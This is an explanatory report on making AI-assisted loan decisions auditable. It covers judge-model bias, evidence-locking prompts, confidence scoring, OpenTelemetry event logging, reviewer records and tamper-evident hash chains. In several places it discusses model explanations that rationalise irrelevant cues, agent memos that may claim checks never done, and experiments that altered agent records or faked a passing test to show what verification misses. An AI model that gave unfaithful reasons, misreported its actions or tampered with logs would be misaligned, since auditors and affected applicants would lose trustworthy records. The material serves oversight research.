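The result was clearer when the researchers changed a summary's style. They padded one summary with redundant text and checked whether the explanations reflected the padding, for example by praising the extra length as detail. Between 30% and 55% of the explanations given after direct verdicts did so. When the researchers made one summary sound more confident, the share was 48% to 67%. A loan model could likewise score an application higher for a well-phrased cover letter and record the reason as good documentation.

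### Locking evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues propose a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference, which delays the verdict until the model has committed itself to evidence:

1. The model writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It must support each note with a quotation or an exact reference, and it may not give a verdict.
2. The system locks the notes. The model gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only what is in them.
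3. The system combines the scores, with equal weights unless the user sets others. The model gives the overall verdict and a one-sentence justification that refers to the locked notes.

In the loan case, the model would have to quote the lines on income and debts that bear on repayment capacity before writing the score of 55. Code could then check that each quotation appears in the file, which isn't possible for a sentence that quotes nothing.

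Under this protocol, the labels had almost no effect. Gemma-2-9B declared a tie in 937 of 1,000 cases without labels, 925 with true labels, 923 with flipped labels and 928 with placebos, and it split the rest nearly evenly. Across the five models, the correct labels led to a revised verdict in only 5% to 22% of cases. The share of explanations that took up the padding fell to between 15% and 26%.

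Naming the criteria without locking any evidence did much less. In an intermediate protocol, the prompt listed the four criteria but asked only for a verdict and an explanation. Gemma-2-9B then chose candidate 1 in 97 cases without labels and in 680 with true labels. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that this protocol was even more susceptible to labels than the direct verdict. This is partly because it produced so many ties without labels, which left more verdicts for the labels to change. With labels, four of the five models still chose candidate 1 less often under this protocol than under the direct verdict.

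The main weakness of the locking experiment is that nearly all its pairs were close to equal in quality. A judge that always declared a tie would be unaffected by the labels, but it would also be useless. The paper includes some pairs with a real difference in quality, in which language-model summaries almost always beat extracted ones, but it doesn't break those results down by protocol, so they don't show whether a judge with locked evidence still recognises the better summary. A loan model also can't declare a tie, because it has to write a number.

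Locking the notes also leaves the choice of evidence to the model. If the prompt includes the address when the model writes its notes, the model may quote one applicant's debts and another's savings depending on where they live. Every quotation would be genuine, and the scores would follow from the notes. The model may also draw on the full file when scoring if it is still in the prompt, despite an instruction to use "only" the locked notes. A lender can prevent this by sending the notes alone in a new call.

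A quotation also can't show what is missing from a file. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven judge models pairs of answers in which the worse answer had a known flaw. In some pairs, that flaw was an omitted qualification. On a deliberately difficult set, the models identified the better answer in only 33% to 57% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, 76.3%, but scored 36.7% on omissions. The set had only 30 omission pairs and the models are no longer current, so the general difficulty with omissions matters more than the exact figures. In a loan file, the missing item could be a letter confirming that the applicant has already repaid a debt.

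Li and colleagues also checked whether the explanation given with a correct verdict identified the actual flaw. Estimates of how often it did ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the margins of error were so wide that the researchers call this part exploratory. The results do suggest that a model can reach the right answer and still cite the wrong grounds.

Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to irrelevant cues is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. They tested only summaries and reported no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds. Two of Mistral-7B's rows for the locked protocol add up to 1,005 verdicts instead of 1,000. The protocol is sensible for a lender to try, but the study doesn't show that the quoted evidence caused the score.

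### Confidence scores for single fields

Some systems attach a confidence score to each field, which readers could easily mistake for a measure of how much the field mattered. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes one such method, CONSTRUCT, developed by Cleanlab, where Goh and Mueller both work. Another model, the verifier, reads the original prompt, the schema and the finished output, and estimates how likely each value is to be correct.

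One example is an invoice dated February 12, 2024 for $1,530.00. The first model extracts the supplier and currency correctly but gives the date as 2024-02-31 and the amount as 1530.50. CONSTRUCT scores the supplier at 0.99, the currency at 0.98, the amount at 0.16 and the date at 0.03, so a reviewer can go straight to the two wrong fields.

The method makes five calls to the verifier. Some ask for a score for the whole output, some for a score for every field, and some for a list of suspicious fields followed by an overall score. To turn n field scores Sᵢ into a score for the document, it uses the harmonic mean:

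S_doc = n / Σᵢ (1 / Sᵢ)

This formula gives low scores a strong influence because one wrong field makes the document wrong. For the four invoice scores, it gives about 0.10, whereas an ordinary average gives 0.54. CONSTRUCT then averages this result with the verifier's other overall scores, which gives the invoice a final score of 0.18.

Even a small error rate per field can leave many documents with at least one error. In a test on extracting personal details, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of documents entirely right. A lender that extracts dozens of figures from bank statements and payslips should expect errors in some of its files, and confidence scores could help a loan officer find the errors.

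Goh and Mueller found that a verifier detected errors better when it checked one field per call than when it checked all fields in one call, though they report that CONSTRUCT did better than both. Rao and Callison-Burch found almost no difference between the two approaches for scoring. The number of fields may explain the different results, since some of Goh and Mueller's outputs had 56 fields, while the rubrics had at most ten criteria. Goh and Mueller also used GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, as the verifier.

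In the loan case, a confidence of 0.98 for the ratio would mean that the 43% figure probably matches the documents, not that the ratio lowered the capacity score. The verifier receives only the prompt and the output, so it has no information about what caused the first model's output. Similarly, a high score for the sentence in the reason field would mean that the verifier rated it as well supported by the file, which is closer to showing that the reason is plausible than that it is faithful.

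A confidence score for the 55 is harder to interpret because no document contains the correct value. The verifier can only provide a second judgment, and models tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined one decision model's most confident errors on graded criteria and found that the language models repeated 96.0% of them, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed about many of these cases, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Even so, a second model's agreement is weak evidence that 55 was the right score for this applicant.

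## Recording the events behind a decision

A year after the loan refusal, an auditor can recalculate the 62 only if the lender stored the four breakdown scores and their weights. By then the provider may have withdrawn the model, the lender may have rewritten its policy, and the applicant's debts will probably have changed. The event log therefore has to contain what the system used when it made the decision.

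### The events of the loan case

The table lists the events in the order they happen. For each event, it gives the fields needed and a question that nobody could answer if the event were not recorded. The case and its figures are again invented.

| Event | Fields to store | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Application received | Time, the form as submitted, a copy of each document | Was a wrong figure already in the application? |
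| 2. Credit bureau call | Time, query, full reply | Which debts did the bureau report that day? |
| 3. Policy text retrieved | Document, version, the passages found | Which rules could the model read? |
| 4. Prompt assembled | Template version, finished prompt | Did the model see the applicant's address? |
| 5. Model call | Model requested, model that answered, temperature and other settings, output schema | Which model wrote the scores, and under what settings? |
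| 6. Raw output | The exact text returned, why generation stopped | Did the model write the reason before the scores? |
| 7. Aggregation | Breakdown scores, weights, code version, total of 62 | Did the code add up the scores correctly? |
| 8. Threshold applied | Threshold of 65 and its version, result "decline" | Did other applicants that day face the same threshold? |
| 9. Review | Reviewer, what she saw, what she changed | Did anyone check the refusal independently? |
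| 10. Notice sent | Time, exact text | What reason did the applicant receive? |

Several of these fields are version numbers, which are useful only while the lender keeps the versions they refer to. Even then, the template version can't replace the finished prompt. If the code cut off a long bank statement to save space, only the finished prompt would show it.

Suppose again that the 43% includes a car loan that the applicant has already repaid. If the lender's stored copy of the bureau's reply lists the loan as open, the bureau's data were out of date. If it lists the loan as repaid, the mistake happened later, when the code or the model worked out the ratio. A lender that didn't store the reply could ask the bureau again, but the new reply wouldn't show what the bureau sent a year ago.

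The notice sent to the applicant needs its own event in the log because its wording may differ from the reason field. A letter template might turn "Debt-to-income ratio of 43%" into "excessive obligations", and the applicant sees only the letter.

### Joining the events

These events come from different programs, such as the web form, the connection to the bureau, the scoring code and the loan officer's screen. An auditor can put them back together only if they share identifiers:

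- **A case ID** appears on all ten events and on nothing that belongs to another application. The applicant's name won't do, because she may apply twice.
- **A call ID** identifies one attempt to get an output from the model. It appears on events 4 to 7.
- **Version IDs** identify the template, the policy, the model, the code and the threshold. Thousands of cases may share them.

If the first model call takes too long and the code tries again, both attempts may eventually return scores. The log then contains two raw outputs for one case, and only the call ID on the aggregation event shows which one produced the 62.

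Version IDs let an auditor compare one case with others. She could list every applicant with a ratio of about 43% whom the system scored with the same template and model, and check whether their totals were similar. She could also look up who approved that template and when.

Time stamps are less reliable than identifiers for linking events to a decision. The clocks on two machines can differ by more than the time between two events, and a busy system scores many applicants at once.

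### Traces and spans

Software engineers had to link events long before language models, because a single click on a website can start work on many machines. They do it with spans and traces. A span records one operation, with its name, its start and end times, and any other fields the engineer adds. It also has its own ID, the ID of the operation that started it, and a trace ID that it shares with all the other spans from the same request. The spans with the same trace ID form a trace, which software can draw as a tree.

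Here is a trace of the automated part of the loan case:

```
score_application
├── execute_tool credit_bureau
├── retrieval lending_policy
├── assemble_prompt
├── chat loan_model
├── combine_scores
└── apply_threshold
```

The tree shows that the policy search ran as part of this scoring request, and the times would show that it finished before the model call. Neither establishes that the policy affected the scores, because the model may have produced the same scores without the passage.

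The tree also stops before the human review. Cloudflare's *Tracing*, the documentation for its agent tools, describes a trace as covering one turn, meaning one request and its response. An approval within the turn appears as a span in the trace. But the loan officer may open the case the next day, and the notice may go out the day after. The software would probably record these as separate traces, so they need the case ID as well.

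Engineers mostly use traces to find faults and slow operations. A sample is often enough for that, so many systems store only some of their traces. An applicant whose trace was not in the sample would have no record. A lender that builds its event log on tracing software therefore has to store the trace of every decision.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If every program names its fields differently, an auditor has to match up the names before she can compare logs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for spans and other monitoring data, and its semantic conventions standardize the field names. The table shows how OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* would cover the loan events. Software records an "opt-in" field only if the operator switches it on.

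| Information in the loan case | Field | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | Required if available |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
| Temperature | `gen_ai.request.temperature` | Recommended |
| Why generation stopped | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Recommended |
| Text of the prompt | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` | Opt-in |
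| Raw output | `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-in |
| Bureau query and reply | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in |

Every span for a model call must include the names of the operation and the provider. The provider's name can be wrong, because several services imitate OpenAI's interface and the monitoring software may not be able to identify which company's model handled the call.

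Other fields only partly cover what a lender needs. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists a field for a prompt's name but none for its version. For retrieved documents, the conventions specify at least an ID and a relevance score, so a lender would have to add the version of its policy and the text of the retrieved passages. The fields for an evaluation score and an explanation describe how well a model answered, so a lender that stored the applicant's score of 62 there would be labelling it as a grade for the model.

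The list has no fields for a credit threshold, a loan officer's changes or a notice to the applicant. The lender has to define these fields itself and attach them to the same case ID.

Under the conventions, software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and may contain personal data. The model's stated reason for a decision is part of its output, so a log made with the default settings could contain the model's name, the temperature and the number of tokens, but not the reason, such as "Debt-to-income ratio of 43%".

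Operators can instead store the content directly on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable where volumes are manageable and the storage meets any privacy rules, as in testing. For live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, it recommends storing the content separately and recording only a reference on the span. The lender can then let engineers see response times without letting them read payslips. The document leaves a common format for these references to future work.

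According to Cloudflare, the framework Think stores messages only if a developer turns this on, while another framework, Flue, stores them by default. Software that follows the conventions may also let operators shorten or edit messages before storing them, for example to remove names. The lender should record any such change, or an auditor may mistake the edited prompt for the one the model received.

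These spans appear only after someone has connected the software that produces them. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that doing this for each new framework takes substantial engineering time. Engineers have to match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

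A lender could instead route its model calls through a gateway, a program that sits between its software and the provider and logs what passes. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points out that a gateway can't log steps that don't pass through it. In the loan case, it would record the model call but miss the weighted total, the threshold and the review.

The conventions are not final. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* labelled them "Development". The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News*, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now directs readers there. On August 21, Wang found the same label and no official release in the new repository. On October 8, the blogger Fngi (2026) still described them as unstable in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*.

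Changes to OpenTelemetry's conventions affect old records as well as new ones. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry told existing tools to keep using the older version by default until users ask for the new one, so a lender's log may contain both names. Fngi warns that a dashboard relying on one name can then miss data without reporting an error. An auditor's search could miss records in the same way, so each event should include the version of the conventions it follows.

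### Recording the reviewer's part

A review event with only a name, a time and the word "confirmed" can't distinguish an officer who read the whole file from one who clicked through. A more useful event might look like this, with invented identifiers:

```
{
  "event_type": "review_completed",
  "case_id": "loan-1",
  "reviewer": "officer-7",
  "screen_version": "3",
  "shown": ["total", "recommendation", "reason"],
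  "opened": [],
  "recommendation": "decline",
  "decision": "decline",
  "changes": [],
  "reviewer_reason": ""
}
```

The "shown" field lists what was on the officer's screen when she opened the case, and "opened" lists the documents she then opened. Here she saw the total, the recommendation and the stated reason, but opened no documents and made no changes. If she had corrected the ratio, "changes" would contain the old figure, the new one and the document she relied on, and the code would log a new aggregation event with the new scores.

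The system should store its own recommendation before the officer sees it. If her decision overwrites the recommendation, nobody can work out how often officers disagree with the model. Ojewale and colleagues give a similar example from a hospital, where a language model drafts visit notes and suggests follow-up. After a series of delayed follow-ups, investigators would need to know how often clinicians accepted the suggestions with few edits.

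An officer who confirms every refusal for a year may have a very accurate model or may not be checking. The list of documents she opened helps only partly to tell which, since she may not have read them. Time on screen is even weaker evidence because she may have been on the phone. Asking her to write a reason lets her say what she relied on, but she could paste the model's sentence.

Logs this detailed also monitor the staff. Ojewale and colleagues say that keeping logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and that access to the logs should also be logged. A lender can limit this monitoring by recording what officers do with a case and leaving out details such as mouse movements, which would add little to an audit.

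### Approvals and waivers

The ten events cover one applicant, but the refusal also depends on earlier decisions by the lender's staff. Someone chose the model, approved the template and set the threshold at 65. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that records these decisions in the same sequence as the technical events. Their design has three layers:

1. **Capture:** Small pieces of software, called emitters, write an event whenever something happens in training, deployment or use, such as a change to a prompt template. Staff record their own decisions through a separate tool.
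2. **Store:** The system adds each event to the end of a log that nobody is supposed to edit, with hashes that make later changes detectable.
3. **Use:** Auditors check the log for changes, filter it by identifier, compare two versions of a deployment and export the events they need.

Staff can record three kinds of decision. An approval authorises something, such as a new model version. A risk waiver permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or scope. An attestation states that something is true, for example that an evaluation is complete. Each record includes the person responsible, the reason, the systems covered, any restrictions and the supporting documents.

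A waiver could matter a great deal to the applicant. Suppose the lender started using a new template two weeks before it had finished testing it for bias, and a manager signed a waiver for that period. If the lender refused the applicant during those two weeks, the auditor would have a good reason to look at the template first. In many organisations, the only record of such a waiver would be an email.

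Ojewale and colleagues define a core schema that all events share: an event ID, a time stamp, the system, the actor, the event type, IDs for the model, dataset and deployment, a field for details, two hashes and an optional signature. An industry can add requirements, such as approval before any deployment. The paper links its design to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires automatic logging in high-risk systems.

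The core schema has no field for an individual case, so a lender would have to put the case ID in the details or add a field. Either is easy, but the schema is designed more for establishing which model and template were in use in March than for reconstructing one applicant's refusal. Ojewale and colleagues also advise organisations to log metadata rather than raw text where possible and to point to fuller internal logs with stricter access. The lender needs those fuller logs for the loan case because they contain the prompt and the stated reason.

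A small open-source Python library implements the design as a proof of concept. It can record training runs, requests to a model and decisions that staff type in, and check whether anyone has altered the log. It can hide the short preview of each request by default. It doesn't encrypt the log or control who reads it. Ojewale and colleagues leave studies with auditors and regulators to future work. The library shows that such a trail is fairly simple to build, but not that a bank's staff would fill in the approvals honestly or that auditors would find what they need.

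Even a complete audit trail shows only the order of events. If refusals rise the week after a template changes, the new template is a likely cause, but the lender may also have had weaker applicants that week. In the paper's banking example, where a customer receives unsuitable mortgage advice, the bank still has to analyse its logs and interview staff to find out why.

### An agent's account of its own work

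In the loan case, code decides which steps to run. Some decision systems leave more of that choice to an agent, a model that chooses steps and carries them out by calling tools. A loan agent might pick which documents to open, write a short program to calculate the debt ratio and finish with a memo. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for such an agent's name, ID and version, but an auditor can't work out from the version alone what the agent did on a given day.

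Suppose the agent's memo says, "I checked the credit report and confirmed the ratio." This is the agent's own account, which the model wrote in the same way as a reason field. The program that contacts the credit bureau can log each call separately, whatever the memo says. If the program logs all its calls and the log has no call for this report, the agent didn't get a new report. If the call is there, it shows that the agent fetched the report, but not that it compared the ratio with it.

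An audit trail should label each event as coming from software, a model or a person, because a record of a model's memo proves only that the model wrote it.

An agent's log can run to hundreds of events, and an auditor who wants to check one sentence has to find the few that matter. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present a tool that links an agent's claims to the actions and files behind them. It works from records of the session instead of asking the agent to report on itself:

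1. Small programs called hooks record when the session starts and stops, when the user sends a prompt, and when the agent asks for permission or uses a tool. The tool also copies the session's full transcript, because hooks can miss some actions.
2. Ordinary code sorts the transcript into trace records, each with a link to the original text. It flags missing or unfamiliar entries instead of dropping them.
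3. A second model, the tracer, groups related records. A command and its output form one group, and several groups form a phase of the work, such as inspecting data or checking results.
4. The tracer adds labelled links between the groups, such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

For the loan memo, a reviewer could start from the 43%, follow a "supports" link to the calculation, and then follow "uses" links to the payslips and the credit report. The reviewer might discover that the agent had counted the car loan. But "supports" means only that the evidence justifies the claim, so the links would look the same if the agent had calculated the ratio correctly and then scored the applicant down for her address.

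Kim and colleagues tried the tool on two sessions with GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, the agent cleaned a set of air-quality measurements and described the daily pattern of pollution. The agent's first script failed because it needed a software package that wasn't installed. The graph linked the final report to this failure, the repair and the successful second run.

In the other session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. Its final status reported one passing test run. The graph showed that an earlier run had tested the main behaviour and a later one had tested a fix for missing nodes, so a reviewer could see which run supported each part of the claim.

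Kim and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two tasks chosen to suit it, but did not test whether reviewers find more errors with it or count how many links are wrong. They acknowledge that the tracer's groups and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and propose rebuilding the graph of the same session several times to see whether it stays the same. For now, a lender could use such a graph to find the relevant records, but should cite the records themselves as evidence.

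### What a deployer often cannot record

A lender that uses an outside provider's model can record what it sends and what comes back, but it can't directly see what happens in between. The provider may add instructions to the prompt, as Anthropic does for structured outputs, and the log identifies the model only by the name the provider reports. If the provider changes something without changing that name, the lender's log won't record the change.

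A missing reasoning trace is the most important of these gaps. Many current models write a trace before their structured output, but some providers withhold it and return only a summary, or nothing. The Codex transcripts that Kim and colleagues used include reasoning summaries only "when present". A summary is further removed from the model's working than the trace is, and the lender can't check it against the trace.

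Standard monitoring doesn't fill this gap because, as Wang notes, spans do not expose a model's private reasoning. OpenTelemetry's conventions include the number of reasoning tokens among their usage figures. That count could show that the model reasoned at length before it gave the applicant 55 for repayment capacity, but not whether the reasoning mentioned her address.

Providers are sharing more records of their activity. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched a public beta in October 2026 that sends OpenTelemetry traces from its platform to the tools its customers already use. This should save lenders some work in connecting their software, but they can see hidden reasoning only if the provider includes it in the traces.

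A lender can at least record whether it received the full reasoning trace, a summary or nothing, so that an auditor doesn't mistake a summary for the full trace. It can also choose a model that returns the full trace, or run an open model on its own machines, where it controls the version and can store everything the model writes. Running its own model takes more effort, and the model may be less capable than the best commercial ones. The lender also holds more sensitive data, because a loan's reasoning trace will probably repeat much of the applicant's file.

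## Showing that a log is complete and unaltered

The lender controls the event log that an auditor might later use to fault its decision. Suppose the applicant complains, and a manager changes the review event so that the loan officer appears to have read the credit report before confirming the refusal. In an ordinary database, this edit may leave no trace. Cryptography can make such an edit detectable with little overhead, but it helps much less when nobody recorded an event or when the record was false from the start.

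### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice for audit logs, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character of the input gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The only way to recover an input from its hash is to guess inputs and hash each guess.

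The input to the hash has to match exactly. Two programs might order the fields of the same JSON event differently and get different hashes, so a logging format has to fix the order of fields and the way numbers are written.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both its own content and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, H is the hash function, and ∥ joins two strings. The first entry has no predecessor, so the library that Ojewale and colleagues built uses the fixed value "GENESIS" instead. The idea is older than AI logging. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of AI agents, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

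Here are three events from the invented loan case. The hashes are also invented, and shortened to four characters.

| Event | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total 62, threshold 65, decline | GENESIS | 3f9a |
| 2 | Officer opened no documents, confirmed refusal | 3f9a | c27e |
| 3 | Notice sent: "Debt-to-income ratio of 43%" | c27e | 81d0 |

The manager now tries to hide his edit:

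1. He changes event 2 to "Officer opened credit report, confirmed refusal". An auditor who recomputes its hash gets 5b14, but the log contains c27e.
2. He replaces the stored hash of event 2 with 5b14. Event 3 still has c27e as its previous hash, so the link between the two events is broken.
3. He corrects the link in event 3. This changes the input to event 3's own hash, which should now be e6a3 instead of 81d0.

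He therefore has to recompute every hash from event 2 to the end of the log.

### What a chain costs

*AuditableLLM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the time and storage needed for a hash chain that records changes to a model. Each entry covers one step of fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further, and includes a hash of the change in the model's parameters. Over 1,000 steps with a small Llama model, logging raised the training time from 59.6 to 63.0 seconds, an increase of 5.7%, or 3.4 milliseconds per step. Each entry took up about 611 bytes, and checking 1,000 entries took 0.04 seconds.

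The checker also caught every deleted, reordered or corrupted record in 20 trials of each kind. This result follows from how a chain works, so the trials mainly show that the software was written correctly.

A lender that fine-tunes its own model could use such a log to show how it produced the version that scored the applicant, but the log has no entry for her application. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tests a design closer to the loan case because it logs each action an AI agent takes. Logging added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, mostly on synthetic workloads. At that rate, the ten events of the loan case would add about half a millisecond and five kilobytes, which is negligible next to a model call.

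### Missing endings and rewritten logs

Each entry in a chain refers only to the one before it. If someone deletes the last of three events, the first two still pass every check. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but this works only if the auditor knows where the log should end. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that anyone who holds a later entry can detect that the ending is missing.

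The lender could therefore send its auditor the latest hash and the number of entries every night. This checkpoint protects all earlier entries. An event logged at 3 p.m. could still be deleted before midnight, so more frequent checkpoints leave less time for tampering.

A checkpoint also helps detect a complete rewrite of the log. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone with full control of the log can alter event 2 and recompute the rest of the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on an authorisation system for AI agents, acknowledges that such a rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with something stored elsewhere. An outsider can provide that comparison in several ways.

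A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If each log entry is signed, a manager without the private key can't forge a new version. But a lender that holds the key can rewrite its log and sign it again. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs, where the auditor still has to trust the operator if the operator runs the log. An outside signer removes this problem, but the auditor must then trust the signer to protect the key and refuse to sign a second version. Even then, a signature doesn't show that what the lender submitted was true.

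**Timestamps.** Under the RFC 3161 standard, the lender can send a hash of its log to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. The authority never sees the log itself. If the manager rewrites the log in June, he can't get a March timestamp for the new version. However, a dishonest lender could keep two versions from the start, have both timestamped, and later present the one that suits it.

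**Published hashes.** If the lender has to publish its hashes in one agreed place, it can't show different versions to different people without the risk that they will notice. Publishing one for every event would be cumbersome, so the lender can combine many of them in a Merkle tree. For four events with hashes a, b, c and d, the calculation is:

root = H(H(a ∥ b) ∥ H(c ∥ d))

The lender publishes only the root. To prove later that the third event was in the batch, it gives the auditor that event, the hash d and the combined hash H(a ∥ b). The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the published one, without reading the other three events. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing about 20 hashes for a million events.

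Certificate Transparency uses this method on a large scale. It keeps public, append-only logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity, so that outsiders can spot wrongly issued certificates. A lender could publish the roots of its log while keeping its loan files private, as it must.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a blockchain. Each published value also covers the one before it:

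R_t = H(M_t ∥ R_{t−1})

M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, and R_t is the value published on the blockchain. If the lender later withholds a whole batch, the next value won't match. Publishing 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost $2.30. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain only when the parties to a dispute haven't already agreed on a neutral third party. Otherwise, a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. A lender usually has an external auditor and a regulator, so it can probably do without a blockchain.

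None of these methods forces the lender to produce the events. If the lender loses them, the auditor has nothing to check against the root.

### Events that never reached the log

A log can pass all these checks and still be incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories with identical logs. Suppose the lender claims that an officer reviewed every refusal in March. In one history, the claim is true. In the other, the lender also sent one refusal without a review and logged nothing about it. No test of the log alone can distinguish the two histories. Signatures and outside checkpoints don't help, because they cover only the entries that someone submitted.

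The remedy is reconciliation, which means comparing the log with records that someone else keeps. The lender might use these:

| Event in the lender's log | Record to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Application received | The confirmation sent to the applicant |
| Credit bureau call | The bureau's own list of queries |
| Model call | The model provider's usage records |
| Notice sent | The delivery service's records |

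The lender's log and the provider's records have to be checked against each other in both directions. A model call that appears only in the provider's records suggests that the lender's log is incomplete. For example, the lender may have scored the applicant twice and kept only one result. A call that appears only in the lender's log may never have happened.

Zhao illustrates the method with a constructed case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The gateway's record doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth, because staff could have used the same account. Zhao concludes that the email's status is undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

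The lender's claim that it reviewed every refusal is easier to disprove than to prove. One refusal without a review would disprove it, as long as the review log is complete for that period. If part of the log has been lost, a missing review could be a gap in the records rather than a breach of policy. To prove the claim, the lender has to match every refusal notice to a review, using a complete list of notices.

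*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested reconciliation on coding agents. A coding agent is run by a program called a harness, which passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the record. In 28 runs, the researchers made a harness either omit the model's reply from the record or add a sentence that the model never wrote. The harness's hash chain passed verification every time, but a separate ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model exposed all 28 changes.

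The researchers then fixed their comparison rules in advance and collected 84 new runs. The rules found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier set, the rules written beforehand flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, and the number fell to one only after the researchers added exceptions. A lender should expect similar false alarms at first, since two systems can record the same event differently for harmless reasons.

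Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and left both the reply and the rejection out of the record. For this or a related reason, 19 of 28 records were missing tool calls the model had made. Each record looked orderly, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

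Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. On a separate set of altered records, the AI reader with the best balance between detecting changes and avoiding false alarms detected 49% of the changes, while a majority of human readers detected 37%.

The study covered short coding tasks, and a comparable loan system would need its own rules. Dai and colleagues also assume that the harness can't write to the ledger or contact the model by another route. A lender that runs the ledger itself could alter both records, but the model provider's copies can help here. In the 84 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. A lender could ask its provider to keep such copies, although this leaves another company holding more personal data.

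### False entries

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the 43% wrongly includes the repaid car loan, the auditor can find the error only by checking with an outside source, such as the bank that made the loan, and that source may also be wrong.

A second record helps only if it gets its information independently, because a false statement can enter two records at once. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a software test's result from fail to pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record, so the false result also appeared in the ledger of model traffic. A different part of the ledger, which recorded the programs that ran, contained the test program's original exit code and exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

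Even with an independent record, the provider can confirm only that the model wrote "Debt-to-income ratio of 43%" in the reason field, not that the ratio lowered the score.

### Proposed standards for signed records

No finished standard yet specifies how a lender should sign an AI system's records. Several proposals exist as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, which counts only as work in progress and expires after six months unless its author updates it.

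*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a JSON format with hash chains and optional signatures. The first version, from March, was due to expire on September 29. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs each record and an independent custodian runs the log. That draft was due to expire on October 15. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so the agent can't forge its own trail. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packages a signed, hash-chained log with a small program for checking it. This September draft expires in March 2027.

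These proposals differ most in who holds the signing key. An agent without the key can't forge entries, but the lender still can if one of its own departments runs the platform. Emirdag's independent custodian offers stronger protection against forgery by the lender.

An IETF working group has adopted AIMS, a broader draft on the identity of AI agents. According to Zhao, the draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields omit important details, such as the recipient of an email. Formal standards for AI logging are closer to completion. Zhao reports that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 reached a final-draft stage in August 2026 and that the European prEN 18229-1 was under approval in late September.

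The EU AI Act's logging rule doesn't call for "tamper-proof" records, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out. An unprotected log still has some value as evidence because an auditor can compare it with other records, though the lender would have a harder time defending any entry that appears nowhere else. The article's author, who is developing a signing tool, goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it secretly.

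### Erasing personal data

A log designed to resist deletion may contain data that the lender later has to delete. The loan events include the applicant's income, debts and address. The lender must keep some records for a legal minimum period, but may have to erase her data after that. If it removes her entries from a hash chain, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it.

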